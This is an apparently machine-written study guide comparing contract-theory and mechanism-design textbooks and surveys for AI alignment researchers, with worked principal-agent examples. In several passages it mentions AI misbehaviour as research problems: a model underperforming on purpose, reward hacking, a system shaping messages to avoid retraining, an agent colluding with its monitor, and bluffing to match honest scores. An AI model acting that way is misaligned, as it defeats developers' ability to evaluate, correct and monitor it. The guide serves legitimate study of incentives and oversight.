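# Textbooks and Learning Paths in Contract Theory and Mechanism Design for AI Alignment Researchers

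## What contract theory and mechanism design study, and why alignment researchers read them

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to act well on its behalf when it cannot see everything the other does or knows. Mechanism design, a related branch, studies how to choose rules, such as those for an auction or a vote, so that self-interested parties with private knowledge still produce a good outcome. Economists developed most of the formal theory of both from the 1970s onwards, though the problems are far older.

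Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A contract sets what the agent receives for each outcome that the parties can observe and an outsider can enforce. Alignment researchers are also interested in delegation. The economist Kenneth Arrow remarked in 1968 that a principal picks an agent for its specialised knowledge and therefore can never fully check its work. The same worry applies to a developer whose model writes better code than they do.

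### A tenant farmer and a reward model

One of the earliest cases comes from farming. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, retell Adam Smith's account of tenants who worked the land with the landlord's seed, cattle and tools and gave up half the harvest. The landlord is the principal, the tenant is the agent, and the half share is the contract. French landlords complained that their tenants kept using the cattle for carting, since tenants got all the profit from carting but only half from ploughing.

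Suppose a developer trains a language model with a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score meant to reflect what users prefer. The developer is the principal, the language model is the agent, and the scoring rule serves as the contract. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its initial behavior.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Before training, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as the reward scores, the trained model gives the neutral reply only 23% of the time, and the user gets 1.23 on average. Scores of 0 and 3 raise the neutral share to 69% and the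 user's average to 1.69, so the developer does better by exaggerating the user's preference. The difference between what a principal values and what it should pay for recurs throughout contract theory.

Wang and colleagues describe their model as related to contract design but use none of its tools. A landlord pays out of their own pocket, whereas a developer can raise scores without paying anything, so the model needs an explicit cap on the reward. Without the cap, the developer would set the neutral score as high as possible, and the trained model could drift into incoherent answers that still score well (reward hacking). How far the rest of the analogy holds is disputed.

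### Three information problems

Laffont and Martimort argue that an incentive problem requires two things: the parties want different things, and the agent has information that the principal lacks. Without that private information, the principal could write a contract that dictates everything the agent does. They therefore organize the subject by what information is hidden and from whom.

In hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent did, as with the carting tenant. In an AI example, a firm pays for text from a strong model, but the provider secretly runs a cheaper one. Saig and colleagues designed payment rules for this case in 2024, according to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026). *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats both the choice of technology and the effort as hidden.

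In problems of hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. Economists call this private information the agent's type. Only the tenant knows exactly how the weather affected the crop, for example, and he might blame a poor harvest on the rain. For an AI system, the natural type is capability. A developer who tests a model likewise sees only how it performed, so a model that underperforms on purpose will look like a weaker one.

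Unlike in the other problems, in nonverifiability the principal and agent both see the relevant fact, but no outside enforcer can, so a contract cannot depend on it. Suppose a company buys a coding agent, and both the company and the vendor can see that the agent's code works but will be very hard to maintain. If no court or automatic test can establish that the code is hard to maintain, payment can depend only on the tests passed. Laffont and Martimort hold that nonverifiability alone does not generally prevent the parties from reaching the best outcome, because well-designed rules can get both sides to disclose what they know.

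LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the same three-way division to AI but defines the subject more broadly, including problems that an information gap can cause even when principal and agent share a goal. Laffont and Martimort assign that case to the older theory of teams, which studies coordination and leaves out incentives. In alignment papers, "misalignment" often covers both this case and the case where goals differ, but the tools of contract theory address only the latter.

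### The vocabulary, with a worked example

The remaining terms are easiest to learn in a model small enough to solve by hand. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents the standard such model for hidden action. Action a costs the agent c(a) and brings the principal an average reward of R(a). The principal pays the agent t(x) after outcome x, and T(a) is the average payment when the agent takes action a. On average, the agent ends up with T(a) − c(a) and the principal with R(a) − T(a). An agent who refuses the contract gets zero.

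| Term | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive compatibility | The intended action is the agent's own best choice | T(a) − c(a) ≥ T(b) − c(b) for every other action b |
| Participation constraint | The agent does at least as well by accepting as by refusing | T(a) − c(a) ≥ 0 |
| Limited liability | Payments cannot fall below a floor, usually zero | t(x) ≥ 0 for every outcome x |
| Rent | What the agent receives beyond the minimum needed to make it take part | T(a) − c(a) |
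| First best | The best outcome with full information | the largest R(a) − c(a) over all actions |
| Second best | The best outcome attainable when information is hidden | the largest R(a) − T(a) over all actions and payments that satisfy the first three rows |

In Dütting and colleagues' example, the agent can idle, do ordinary work or do careful work. Idling costs the agent nothing and brings the principal nothing. Ordinary work costs 1 and brings either 1 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 4. Careful work costs 2 and brings 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 6. The first best is careful work, which leaves 6 − 2 = 4 to share. A principal who could watch the agent would pay 2 for careful work and keep all 4.

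Suppose instead that the principal sees only the result, and pays 0, 1 or 3 when the reward is 0, 1 or 7. Ordinary work leaves the agent with 1 and careful work with 2/3, so the agent does ordinary work and the principal keeps 2. The best contract pays 3 after a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. Ordinary and careful work then both leave the agent with 1/2. By convention, an indifferent agent chooses what the principal prefers, which here is careful work, so the principal keeps 3.5. This is 1/2 less than the principal would keep if it could observe the work, and the difference goes to the agent as rent.

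Limited liability is what creates that rent. Let payments go negative, and the principal can charge the agent 4 up front and then hand over the entire reward, whatever it turns out to be. The agent now bears the full consequences of its choice, picks careful work and ends with zero on average, while the principal has its 4 back. (This needs an agent who does not mind risk. One who does would want extra pay for taking the gamble, and a new gap would open.)

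Under hidden information the same definitions apply, but incentive compatibility now concerns the agent's report of its type. If an agent of type θ can make each unit of a good at cost θ, and the principal offers quantity q and payment t according to the reported type, then truth-telling requires t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ t(θ′) − θq(θ′) for every false report θ′. A low-cost agent can always report a high cost and keep the difference in cost on every unit as rent. Laffont and Martimort show that the principal, who cannot observe the agent's cost, does best to reduce this rent by asking the high-cost agent for less than the first-best quantity, even though this is inefficient.

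### One agent or many

A mechanism is a set of allowed messages and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. Dütting and colleagues distinguish mechanism design, which rewards truthful reports, from contract design, which rewards effort. Laffont and Martimort call both incentive theory and instead divide their volumes by the number of agents, with one in the first and several in the second. Contract theory usually deals with one agent, and mechanism design with many agents who report private information.

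The rule of thumb fails often enough to matter. The problem of the high-cost and low-cost producer has one agent, and contract theorists solve it with mechanism design's main tool, the revelation principle. Under this principle, any outcome a mechanism can reach can also be reached by one in which agents report their types and do best by telling the truth. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) combines an auction, in which agents compete and one wins, with a contract for hidden effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* studies a team of language models in which each query carries a penalty for the model that makes it and mostly helps the next model in line, so the problem has many agents and a hidden action.

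Roughly, contract theory applies to alignment when one developer trains or pays one model, and mechanism design applies when several AI systems argue with, grade or monitor one another. Using several systems adds the risk that they collude against the principal.

### The Alignment Project's problem list

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published an unusually specific statement of what alignment researchers want from economists. It launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025 and published *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* on 1 August. The version on the fund's site, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, groups the open problems under four headings.

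The first topic is information design, which concerns what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal. One problem is to find out when debate fails because the debaters have their own goals. Debate is a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other, with the aim of making honesty the winning strategy. Another problem is that the receiver of a message can retrain the sender in response, and a system aware of this may shape its messages to avoid being modified. This second problem has no close parallel in the economics literature.

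Under robust mechanism design, UK AISI asks whether safety measures still work against actions that nobody foresaw. It cites a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that a principal who does not know everything the agent could do should pay the agent a fixed share of the reward. The theorem assumes that no available action could severely harm the principal. That assumption is unsafe for a powerful AI system, so UK AISI asks what the best mechanism would be without it. The third heading, bounded rationality, covers how limits on computation change predicted behaviour. The last covers collusion and commitment among AI systems that may be able to read parts of one another's code, including how to stop an AI agent from colluding with the system that monitors it.

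UK AISI suggests reading for newcomers under each heading. On debate, it recommends Buhl and colleagues (2025) and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025). On mechanism design, it recommends Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), who treat alignment as an incomplete contracting problem, and Bhatt and colleagues (2025) on control evaluations, which are games between a red team and a blue team that test whether a system could do harm if it were misaligned. On collusion, it recommends Critch and colleagues (2022) and Oesterheld and colleagues (2023). None of the suggestions is an economics textbook. The problem statements cite the classic papers on persuasion, cheap talk and robust mechanisms, but a reader who has not already studied those papers will get little from the citations. The list can help an economist find alignment papers, but it gives almost no help to a machine learning researcher who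 wants to learn the economics.

That may be by design, since UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains that the agenda sorts problems by discipline to attract experts from many fields. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and that the first 60 grants include one to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues for work on mechanism and information design. Bergemann and Morris wrote two of the economics papers that the problem list cites. Part of their project concerns "memory design", which uses an AI system's ability to remember or deliberately forget to shape its behaviour. Total funding reached £27 million. Applications have since closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though other academic grants should follow. This is good evidence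 of demand for the research, but not yet evidence that the tools work on AI systems.

### Working fluency and the mathematics behind it

A sensible target for someone coming from machine learning is working fluency, which means being able to read a paper in the field, set up and solve a small model, and say which assumption drives the result. It doesn't require proving new theorems. Readers can test their fluency on two examples. In the optimisation problem of Wang and colleagues, they should be able to find the incentive constraint (the language model responds to the scores as well as it can) and notice that there is no participation constraint. For the three actions above, they should be able to derive the payment of 3 and the profit of 3.5 without consulting the book, and explain why the profit rises to 4 if payments can be negative. Identifying the assumption that drives a result is probably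 the most important of these skills in alignment, because Carroll's theorem will not be the only result that rests on an assumption AI systems break.

As Laffont and Martimort say, finding the optimal contract for a single agent takes only the simple tools of optimisation theory. The awkward part is working out which constraints bind, meaning which ones hold with equality at the solution. The two advise guessing which ones bind, solving the problem, and then checking that the neglected constraints hold. Machine learning researchers usually know constrained optimisation already, since the penalised training objective in the reward model example is a problem of the same kind, but they may not be used to guessing which constraints bind.

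Linear programming duality pairs each minimisation problem that has a linear objective and linear constraints with a maximisation problem that bounds its answer. Many machine learning researchers have hardly used it since they met it in a course, and it is worth an afternoon's revision. Dütting and colleagues find the best contract by solving one linear program per action, each of which gives the smallest average payment that makes the agent choose that action. The dual shows that no payment can make the agent choose an action exactly when some mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes with less effort on average. For example, if an AI model can match the score distribution of honest work with less effort by bluffing on some tasks and working on others, then no payment tied to those scores can make it choose honest work.

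Economists rank gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utility of each outcome, which will look familiar from reinforcement learning. Risk aversion is often new to alignment researchers. Economists represent it with a utility function that flattens as the payoff grows.

Equilibrium is the concept newcomers most often lack. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's choice is its best reply to the others' choices. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium adds private types. Each party knows its own type, assigns probabilities to everyone else's, and has a plan that specifies a choice for every type it might have been. Laffont and Martimort leave this concept to their second volume, which covers settings with several agents. A newcomer can therefore learn hidden action and single-agent hidden information without it, and needs it only for auctions, debate and collusion.

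## The four standard graduate texts compared

Four textbooks cover most of what a graduate course in contract theory or mechanism design teaches. *Contract Theory* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 2005) surveys the whole subject of contracts. *The Theory of Incentives* (Laffont and Martimort, 2002) treats the case of one principal and one agent at length, and a 2001 draft is available for free. *The Economics of Contracts* (Salanié, 2005), now in its second edition, is a short primer. *An Introduction to the Theory of Mechanism Design* (Börgers, 2015) proves the main theorems of mechanism design and includes one chapter by Daniel Krähmer and Roland Strausz.

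All four texts are written for economists, so their examples concern loans, wages, insurance and regulated monopolies, and a machine learning researcher has to work out the applications to AI.

| | Bolton and Dewatripont | Laffont and Martimort | Salanié | Börgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hidden information, hidden action, several agents, repeated and incomplete contracts | One principal and one agent, with hidden information, hidden action and nonverifiability | The basic models, with short chapters on repeated and incomplete contracts | Mechanism design only |
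| Length | 744 pages | 440 pages | 256 pages | 264 pages |
| Mathematics | Calculus and constrained optimisation, some game theory | Constrained optimisation | Elementary calculus; game theory in chapters 4 and 6 | Real analysis and game theory, with full proofs |
| Exercises | 54 in a final chapter; a separate manual solves 27 | None in the book | After chapters 2 to 5 | At the ends of chapters |
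| Free version | None from the publisher | The 2001 draft | None from the publisher | None from the publisher |
| Errata | No list easy to find | No list easy to find | No list easy to find | Four pages, last updated April 2019 |
| Missing | General theorems, contract law | Auctions, teams, collusion between agents | Worked applications, full proofs in chapter 6 | Hidden action, computer science |

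### What kind of book each one is

*Contract Theory* is nearly three times as long as the shortest of the four. Its publisher and Salanié, who wrote a competing book, both describe it as favouring applications over general theorems. Bolton and Dewatripont typically build a small model, solve it by hand and show what it implies for lending, pay or regulation. Each chapter ends with a guide to the literature, which helps a reader trace an unfamiliar term in an alignment paper to its source. The book is also the only one of the four with full chapters on both incomplete contracts and teams of agents who may collude. However, much of the book covers labour economics and corporate finance, which an alignment researcher may never use.

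Laffont and Martimort announced three volumes in their draft but published only the first, dropping the "I" from its title. The second, on several agents, was to include auctions, one agent supervising another, and collusion against the principal. Unfortunately, that is the volume researchers working on AI monitors would want most. The third was to cover imperfect contracts, such as those the parties can renegotiate, and the last chapter of the published book briefly covers some of its topics.

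They cover the one-agent case in much more depth than Salanié, as he says himself. Their section on multi-task incentives is 23 pages long, while his is three. They also give nine pages to audits and four to agents who make mistakes or settle for a good enough payoff.

Their opening chapter is a history of incentive problems, and is more entertaining than the rest. They recount that in 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange, a defender of central planning, still saw no incentive problem in it. He proposed solving the economy's equations on an electronic computer in under a second, which leaves open why a factory manager would report his true costs.

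Salanié's book grew out of graduate lectures at Stanford and at ENSAE, a French school of statistics and economics. It came out in French in 1994 and in English in 1997. He emphasises methods and keeps the book short, referring readers who want a particular application to the original papers. Readers can skip the more advanced sections, which are starred. An appendix covers the game theory.

The most useful part of Salanié's book for a newcomer may be the classification on its fourth page. It sorts models by whether a party's actions or characteristics are hidden, and by whether the informed or the uninformed party moves first. When the uninformed party moves first, hidden actions lead to moral hazard and hidden characteristics lead to adverse selection. When the informed party moves first and its characteristics are hidden, the result is a signalling model, as when a job applicant gets a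 degree to prove ability. In the remaining case, a party with hidden actions proposes the contract. Salanié finds it hard to imagine a real application of this case and knows of no paper that uses it, but an AI agent that proposed the terms of its own supervision seems to fit.

His is also the only one of the four books with a chapter devoted to empirical work. It covers auctions, tests for hidden information in insurance markets, and the problem of differences between people that the data do not record. The other three books' tables of contents list little on whether the theory predicts anything.

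Börgers's book centers on three classic theorems, according to its publisher's abstract. Myerson's theorem identifies the auction that brings the seller the most revenue on average. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no mechanism can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that is immune to strategic voting makes one voter a dictator. Börgers works through examples in chapters 2 to 4, proves the general results in chapters 5 to 7 and then relaxes the assumptions. Unlike the other three texts, the book has no chapter on hidden action, so it cannot replace any of them.

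It helps to have the errata at hand before studying the proofs. In *Corrections for "An Introduction to the Theory of Mechanism Design"*, Börgers (2019) fills several gaps in the proof of Proposition 4.8 and corrects Proposition 7.8, which is false as printed. According to the printed version, if a decision rule chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum of the agents' values, suitable payments can always make truth-telling each agent's best choice, whatever the others report. The proof divides by each agent's weight, so it fails if any weight is zero, and Börgers points to a published counterexample. Most of the other corrections concern misprints, but a wrong inequality can still hold up someone studying alone for an evening.

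### Chapter lists and section numbers

- Bolton and Dewatripont: 1 introduction; 2 hidden information and screening; 3 signalling; 4 hidden action; 5 disclosure of certifiable information; 6 multidimensional incentive problems; 7 bilateral trade and auctions; 8 hidden action with several agents, and collusion; 9 repeated hidden information; 10 repeated hidden action; 11 incomplete contracts and institution design; 12 foundations of contracting with unverifiable information; 13 markets and contracts; then the exercises.
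- Laffont and Martimort: 1 history; 2 hidden information, the basic trade-off; 3 hidden information, further constraints; 4 hidden action, the basic trade-offs; 5 hidden action, further constraints; 6 nonverifiability; 7 mixed models; 8 repeated contracts under full commitment; 9 limits and extensions.
- Salanié: 1 introduction; 2 hidden information, general theory; 3 hidden information, examples and extensions, including auctions and collusion; 4 signalling; 5 hidden action; 6 dynamics of complete contracts; 7 incomplete contracts; 8 empirical work; appendix on game theory.
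- Börgers: 1 introduction; 2 screening; 3 Bayesian mechanisms, examples; 4 dominant strategy mechanisms, examples; 5 incentive compatibility; 6 Bayesian mechanisms; 7 dominant strategy mechanisms; 8 utility that money cannot transfer; 9 informational interdependence; 10 robust mechanism design; 11 dynamic mechanism design.

In a dominant strategy mechanism, truth-telling is best for each agent whatever the others do, while in a Bayesian mechanism it is best on average, given what the agent believes about the others.

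Section numbers in Laffont and Martimort differ between the free draft and the printed book because the draft counts each chapter's introduction as section 1, while the book leaves introductions unnumbered. Draft section numbers are therefore one higher than the printed ones. For example, the multi-task problem is section 5.3 in the draft and 5.2 in print, and the revelation principle is 2.10 in the draft and 2.9 in print. Chapter 8 is an exception because its sections changed before publication. Repeated hidden action is 8.4 in the draft and 8.2 in print, and the printed section 8.3, on implicit incentives, is not a separate section in the draft.

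The treatment of a continuum of types is also easy to miss. It is in Appendix 2.1 of the draft, at the end of chapter 2, but Yildirim's (2019) syllabus for a Duke University course, *Topics in Economics*, assigns it from the appendix to chapter 3 of the printed book.

### Where each book starts

The books differ in how simple their first models are, which matters more to someone studying alone than to a student with a lecturer. For hidden information, the choice is between two types and a continuum of types. Laffont and Martimort begin with a producer whose cost is either low or high, then allow more than two types, and leave the continuum to an appendix. Bolton and Dewatripont also begin with two types but reach the continuum later in the same chapter. Salanié spends about nine pages on two types, then moves to a continuum, which he calls the standard model. Börgers reaches a continuum by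 page 13.

For example, suppose a principal values q units of a good at 10q − q²/2, so one more unit is worth 10 − q. The agent's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. With full information, the principal orders units until the last one is worth what it costs, so it orders 8 units from a low-cost agent and 6 from a high-cost one.

If only the agent knows its cost, each unit the principal orders from the high-cost agent adds 2 to the low-cost agent's rent, because the low-cost agent could claim a cost of 4. The two types are equally likely, so the principal should treat each of those units as if it cost 4 + 2 = 6, and therefore orders only 4 from the high-cost agent. The low-cost agent still makes 8 units and earns a rent of 2 × 4 = 8. We can solve the problem by guessing that the high-cost agent is only just willing to take part and the low-cost agent is only just willing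 to tell the truth, then checking the other two constraints.

If the cost can be anything between 2 and 4, the agent has infinitely many possible lies and nobody can check them one by one. Write U(θ) for the rent of an agent with cost θ. A small rise in θ costs the agent that amount on each of the q(θ) units it makes, so U′(θ) = −q(θ). An agent with cost 4 gets no rent, and every other agent's rent is the area under the quantity curve between its own cost and 4. Putting that into the principal's average payoff and choosing the best quantity for each cost gives

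10 − q(θ) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ),

where f is the probability density of the cost and F(θ) is the probability that the cost is below θ. If all costs between 2 and 4 are equally likely, F(θ)/f(θ) = θ − 2 and the principal orders q(θ) = 12 − 2θ. This quantity falls as the cost rises, which is the remaining condition for truth-telling. The agents at the two extremes still make 8 and 4 units. An agent with cost 3 makes 6, where the first best is 7, and the rent of the lowest-cost agent rises from 8 to 12.

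The two-type version makes the reason for the distortion obvious, and a newcomer can reproduce it from memory. But research papers mostly use a continuum of types, as Laffont and Martimort acknowledge, and someone who has read only their main chapters will get stuck at F(θ)/f(θ). Salanié covers both versions in thirty pages, with less explanation at each step. Börgers teaches the general method straight away, but presents it as a proof.

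The first item in Börgers's errata illustrates how detailed his proofs are. The rent formula depends on recovering the function U by integrating its derivative. Börgers justified this step with a theorem that covers only the interior of the interval of types, and the correction adds an argument about the two endpoints. Readers who want to apply the formula can ignore this gap, but those who want to prove new theorems about mechanisms should probably learn to notice it.

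A simple hidden-action model has two effort levels and two outcomes. Laffont and Martimort start with this model, add more outcomes, then more effort levels, and finally let effort vary continuously. Bolton and Dewatripont start with two outcomes and reach the general case within a single chapter. Salanié's standard model has finitely many actions and outcomes, and he treats the infinite versions as extensions.

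A model with two outcomes keeps the algebra easy, but every contract in it is a fixed sum plus a bonus for success, so the reader never has to ask how payment should vary across outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the best contract can have a strange shape and may even pay less for a better result. A self-taught reader who stops after the two-outcome model will not see why economists have worked so hard to explain the simple contracts that people actually use.

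When effort is continuous, the usual method is the first-order approach, which requires only that the derivative of the agent's payoff with respect to effort be zero, instead of requiring that the effort be the agent's best choice. As machine learning researchers will recognise, a zero derivative does not guarantee a global maximum, so a contract can meet this condition even though the agent prefers a quite different level of effort. Yildirim uses Laffont and Martimort as the main text but sends students to chapter 4 of Bolton and Dewatripont for this method, which suggests that the longer book explains it better.

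### What reviewers and course syllabuses suggest

Writers on the subject usually name Bolton and Dewatripont as the standard text. Ranneva (2020), in *Contract theory as a unified discipline*, calls it the definitive English text for graduate students at all leading universities and the most general overview of the field. Itoh, in *Contract Theory*, calls it a standard textbook. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* recommends it as a good overview of the literature that grew out of the two Nobel laureates' work.

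Syllabuses are better evidence, because a lecturer has to teach from the chosen book for a term, and they show less agreement on which text to use. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Readings* bases a course on Bolton and Dewatripont and covers every chapter in detail except the introduction and chapter 5. At Duke, Yildirim makes Laffont and Martimort the textbook and Bolton and Dewatripont optional. The University of Oslo's *Required books* (2016) lists Laffont and Martimort and a general microeconomics text. Ranneva's "all leading universities" is therefore an exaggeration.

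Chapter 5 is worth reading for alignment researchers, even though MIT omits it. It covers when a party that can prove what it knows will choose to reveal it, which is close to what researchers working on debate need to know.

*Microeconomics 2* (Martimort and Rey, 2024), the syllabus of a master's course in Toulouse, pairs chapters 2 and 3 of Laffont and Martimort with chapter 2 of Bolton and Dewatripont for hidden information, and chapters 4 and 5 with chapter 4 for hidden action. These pairings help readers who want to switch between the books, and they fit the difference in depth, since Laffont and Martimort spend two chapters on each topic and Bolton and Dewatripont spend one. Toulouse was Laffont's university and is still Martimort's, so the course is weak evidence of how outsiders rate their book.

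Readers can also shorten Laffont and Martimort's long second chapter by following Yildirim's syllabus, which assigns only sections 1 to 9, 11, 14 and 15. In the printed numbering, the omitted sections cover more general utility functions, commitment and mechanisms that use random choices.

There is less independent opinion on Börgers. According to the abstract of Diamantaras's (2016) review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the book is intended for advanced undergraduates and graduate students with a good understanding of game theory. For a machine learning researcher, the game theory requirement matters most. Diamantaras was not a disinterested reviewer, because he had co-written a rival textbook in 2009. Douban's *《机制设计理论》所提及的相关参考书*, a reader's list of books that Börgers mentions, quotes a remark that the 2009 book is the closest to Börgers's own.

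### What all four lack

In an endorsement of Laffont and Martimort's book, the economist James Mirrlees predicted that it would be the standard technical reference for a number of years, and possibly for many if the field stopped developing so rapidly. The field has kept developing rapidly, but three of the four books are more than twenty years old, and the fourth came out in the same year as Carroll's theorem on linear contracts.

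Most research on robust contracts like Carroll's has appeared since then. Yildirim added Carroll's article to the reading list because neither textbook contains it. The books do cover some precursors to this work. Laffont and Martimort discuss linear sharing rules in their last chapter, and Salanié has a starred section of about two pages on the robustness of contracts. Börgers devotes a chapter to robust mechanism design, but that literature mainly concerns the designer's uncertainty about what agents believe about one another, rather than about what they can do. In Toulouse, Martimort and Rey teach the topic from journal articles.

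None of the books covers algorithmic contract theory, the study of how hard it is to compute a good contract and how to learn one from data. The introduction by Dütting and colleagues covers much of this material for hidden action. According to the Douban list, Börgers acknowledged leaving out computer scientists' contributions to mechanism design. He also left out implementation theory, the design of mechanisms that have no bad equilibria alongside the good one, because others had explained it well and it needs different techniques.

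AI agents are absent, and so is any agent that the principal can copy, inspect or retrain. Laffont and Martimort state their assumptions explicitly. Both parties are fully rational, the principal knows how likely each type is, the agent can only accept or refuse the offer, and a benevolent court enforces whatever they sign. They also acknowledge that assuming a benevolent court is a stronger assumption than it seems, because judges need incentives too. This explicitness makes their book good practice for finding which assumption drives a result.

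*Contracts between Legal Persons*, a review of contract law for economists, observes that neither Laffont and Martimort nor Bolton and Dewatripont discuss contract law or the role of courts in enforcing it. Researchers who want to know who would enforce a contract with an AI developer or an AI agent will need other sources.

### Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green as a substitute

Many economics students first encounter this material in a general textbook, *Microeconomic Theory* by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green (1995). Three of its chapters can replace parts of the specialised texts. Chapter 13 covers markets with hidden information, including signalling and screening. Chapter 14 covers the principal–agent problem, with hidden action and hidden information, and chapter 23 covers mechanism design.

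Lecturers already use it this way. Martimort and Rey list chapters 13 and 14 alongside the specialised books for hidden information, and chapter 14 for hidden action. Peking University's course *Mechanism Design and Contract Theory* assigns chapter 23 for basic mechanism design.

Chapter 14 of the general textbook is a reasonable substitute for the opening parts of chapters 2 and 4 of Laffont and Martimort, and chapter 23 for the central results in the first seven chapters of Börgers. The book has no chapter on multi-task incentives, repeated contracts or incomplete contracts, two of which come up often in alignment papers. Its main advantage is that it also teaches the prerequisites, with expected utility in chapter 6 and game theory, which Börgers expects readers to know, in chapters 7 to 9.

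### Which book suits which reader

Laffont and Martimort is the best choice for most machine learning researchers because the mathematics is familiar, the steps are small, the assumptions are explicit, and the draft is free. It has no exercises, which is a weakness for someone studying alone. *Introduction to Incentive Theory* (Laffont and Martimort, 2003), a separate set of problems, circulates on document-sharing sites. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignments* has free homework, although some of it refers to problems in Bolton and Dewatripont.

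Bolton and Dewatripont's *Contract Theory* suits someone who wants a single reference book to consult occasionally for years, or who works on teams of agents or incomplete contracts. It also suits anyone who learns by solving problems, because *Solutions Manual to Accompany Contract Theory*, by Campbell, Cohen and colleagues, gives complete solutions to half of the exercises. There is no need to read all 744 pages of the textbook.

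Salanié suits a reader who is comfortable with terse mathematics and has only a couple of weeks, ideally with a colleague to ask when the book skips a step. Börgers is for researchers who want to design rules for several AI systems with private information and prove that those rules work. Chapter 23 of Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green is enough for someone who only wants to follow such a proof in a paper.

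## Shorter surveys and lecture notes

Several surveys and sets of lecture notes cover much of the same ground as the textbooks in far fewer pages, and most are free. The shortest is the 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues, at 16 journal pages. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) is book-length. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) covers teams and agents who can combine many actions.

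Economists wrote most of the other short texts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics. Bergemann and Morris's *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012) summarises a decade of their research. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) sets out a graduate course in note form. Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares the Western literature with a Soviet and Russian one that developed alongside it.

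| | Length | What the reader needs | Proofs | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues, 2026 introduction | 16 pages | Probability, linear programming | Some, in outline | Risk aversion, screening, incomplete contracts |
| Dütting and colleagues, 2024 monograph | 202 pages | The same, plus some complexity theory | More detail than the introduction | Risk aversion in its basic model |
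| Feldman | One article | Combinatorial optimisation, which it reviews | Algorithms and structural results | More than two outcomes, several principals |
| Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007 | 29 pages | Very little | A rough one of the revelation principle | Most of hidden action |
| Bergemann and Morris | 62 pages | Game theory and basic mechanism design | Main results, illustrated by an auction | Uncertainty about what agents can do |
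| Stole | About 85 pages | Calculus, Lagrange multipliers | Most theorems in the hidden-action part | Incomplete contracts, anything after 1999 |
| Novikov | 132 pages | Game theory | None | Teaching of any kind |

### Surveys by computer scientists

The 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues is the obvious first thing for a machine learning researcher to read. It goes from the definition of a contract to open research problems within 13 pages. About half of it covers algorithmic contract theory, including how far simple contracts fall short of the best ones. It outlines several proofs and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, so someone could finish it in a day without being able to prove its results. The ordering of actions and rewards may briefly confuse readers, because the text describes it as highest to lowest but the example runs from lowest to highest.

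The monograph costs $310 from the publisher, but its authors have put a free version online. Its early chapters follow the same path as the introduction at a slower pace. The later ones go further. Chapter 6 covers agents with private types, chapter 8 covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, and chapter 9 covers vague, incomplete and ambiguous contracts. Chapter 11 includes scoring rules, which reward accurate forecasts and matter to anyone who wants honest reports from a model.

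Dütting and colleagues borrow Salanié's classification of incentive problems but replace his label "signalling" with "Bayesian persuasion" or "information design", a term that readers of UK AISI's problem list will recognise. They also think it reasonable to assume that programmed AI agents show "hyper-rationality" that would be hard to attribute to people. It is worth checking that assumption before applying a result to a language model.

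Feldman addresses a difficulty that the basic model hides, which is that an agent who can choose any combination of n actions has 2ⁿ options, so solving one linear program per option quickly becomes impractical. In Feldman's example, a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Three actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If the principal gives the agent a share α of the reward, the agent takes the first action once α reaches 1/3, the second at 1/2 and the third at 4/5. The principal therefore needs to compare only these three shares, which give it expected payoffs of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2. It offers 1/2, so the agent skips the third action, even though that action would add more to the project's expected value than it costs.

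The switching points are harder to find when the value of one action depends on the others. Feldman describes a recursive search:

1. Find the agent's best combination at a low share and at a high share.
2. Work out the share at which the agent would be indifferent between those two combinations.
3. Find the agent's best combination at that share, and repeat on either side until nothing new turns up.

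(Feldman's text has the formula for the indifference point upside down. The algorithm has it the right way up.)

The search is fast only if there are few switching points and the agent's own problem is easy. Both are true under a condition called gross substitutes, where the agent can find an optimal set of actions by adding one at a time, always picking the one with the largest net gain. Gross substitutes is a stricter version of submodularity, a property many machine learning researchers know, in which each addition is worth less as the set grows.

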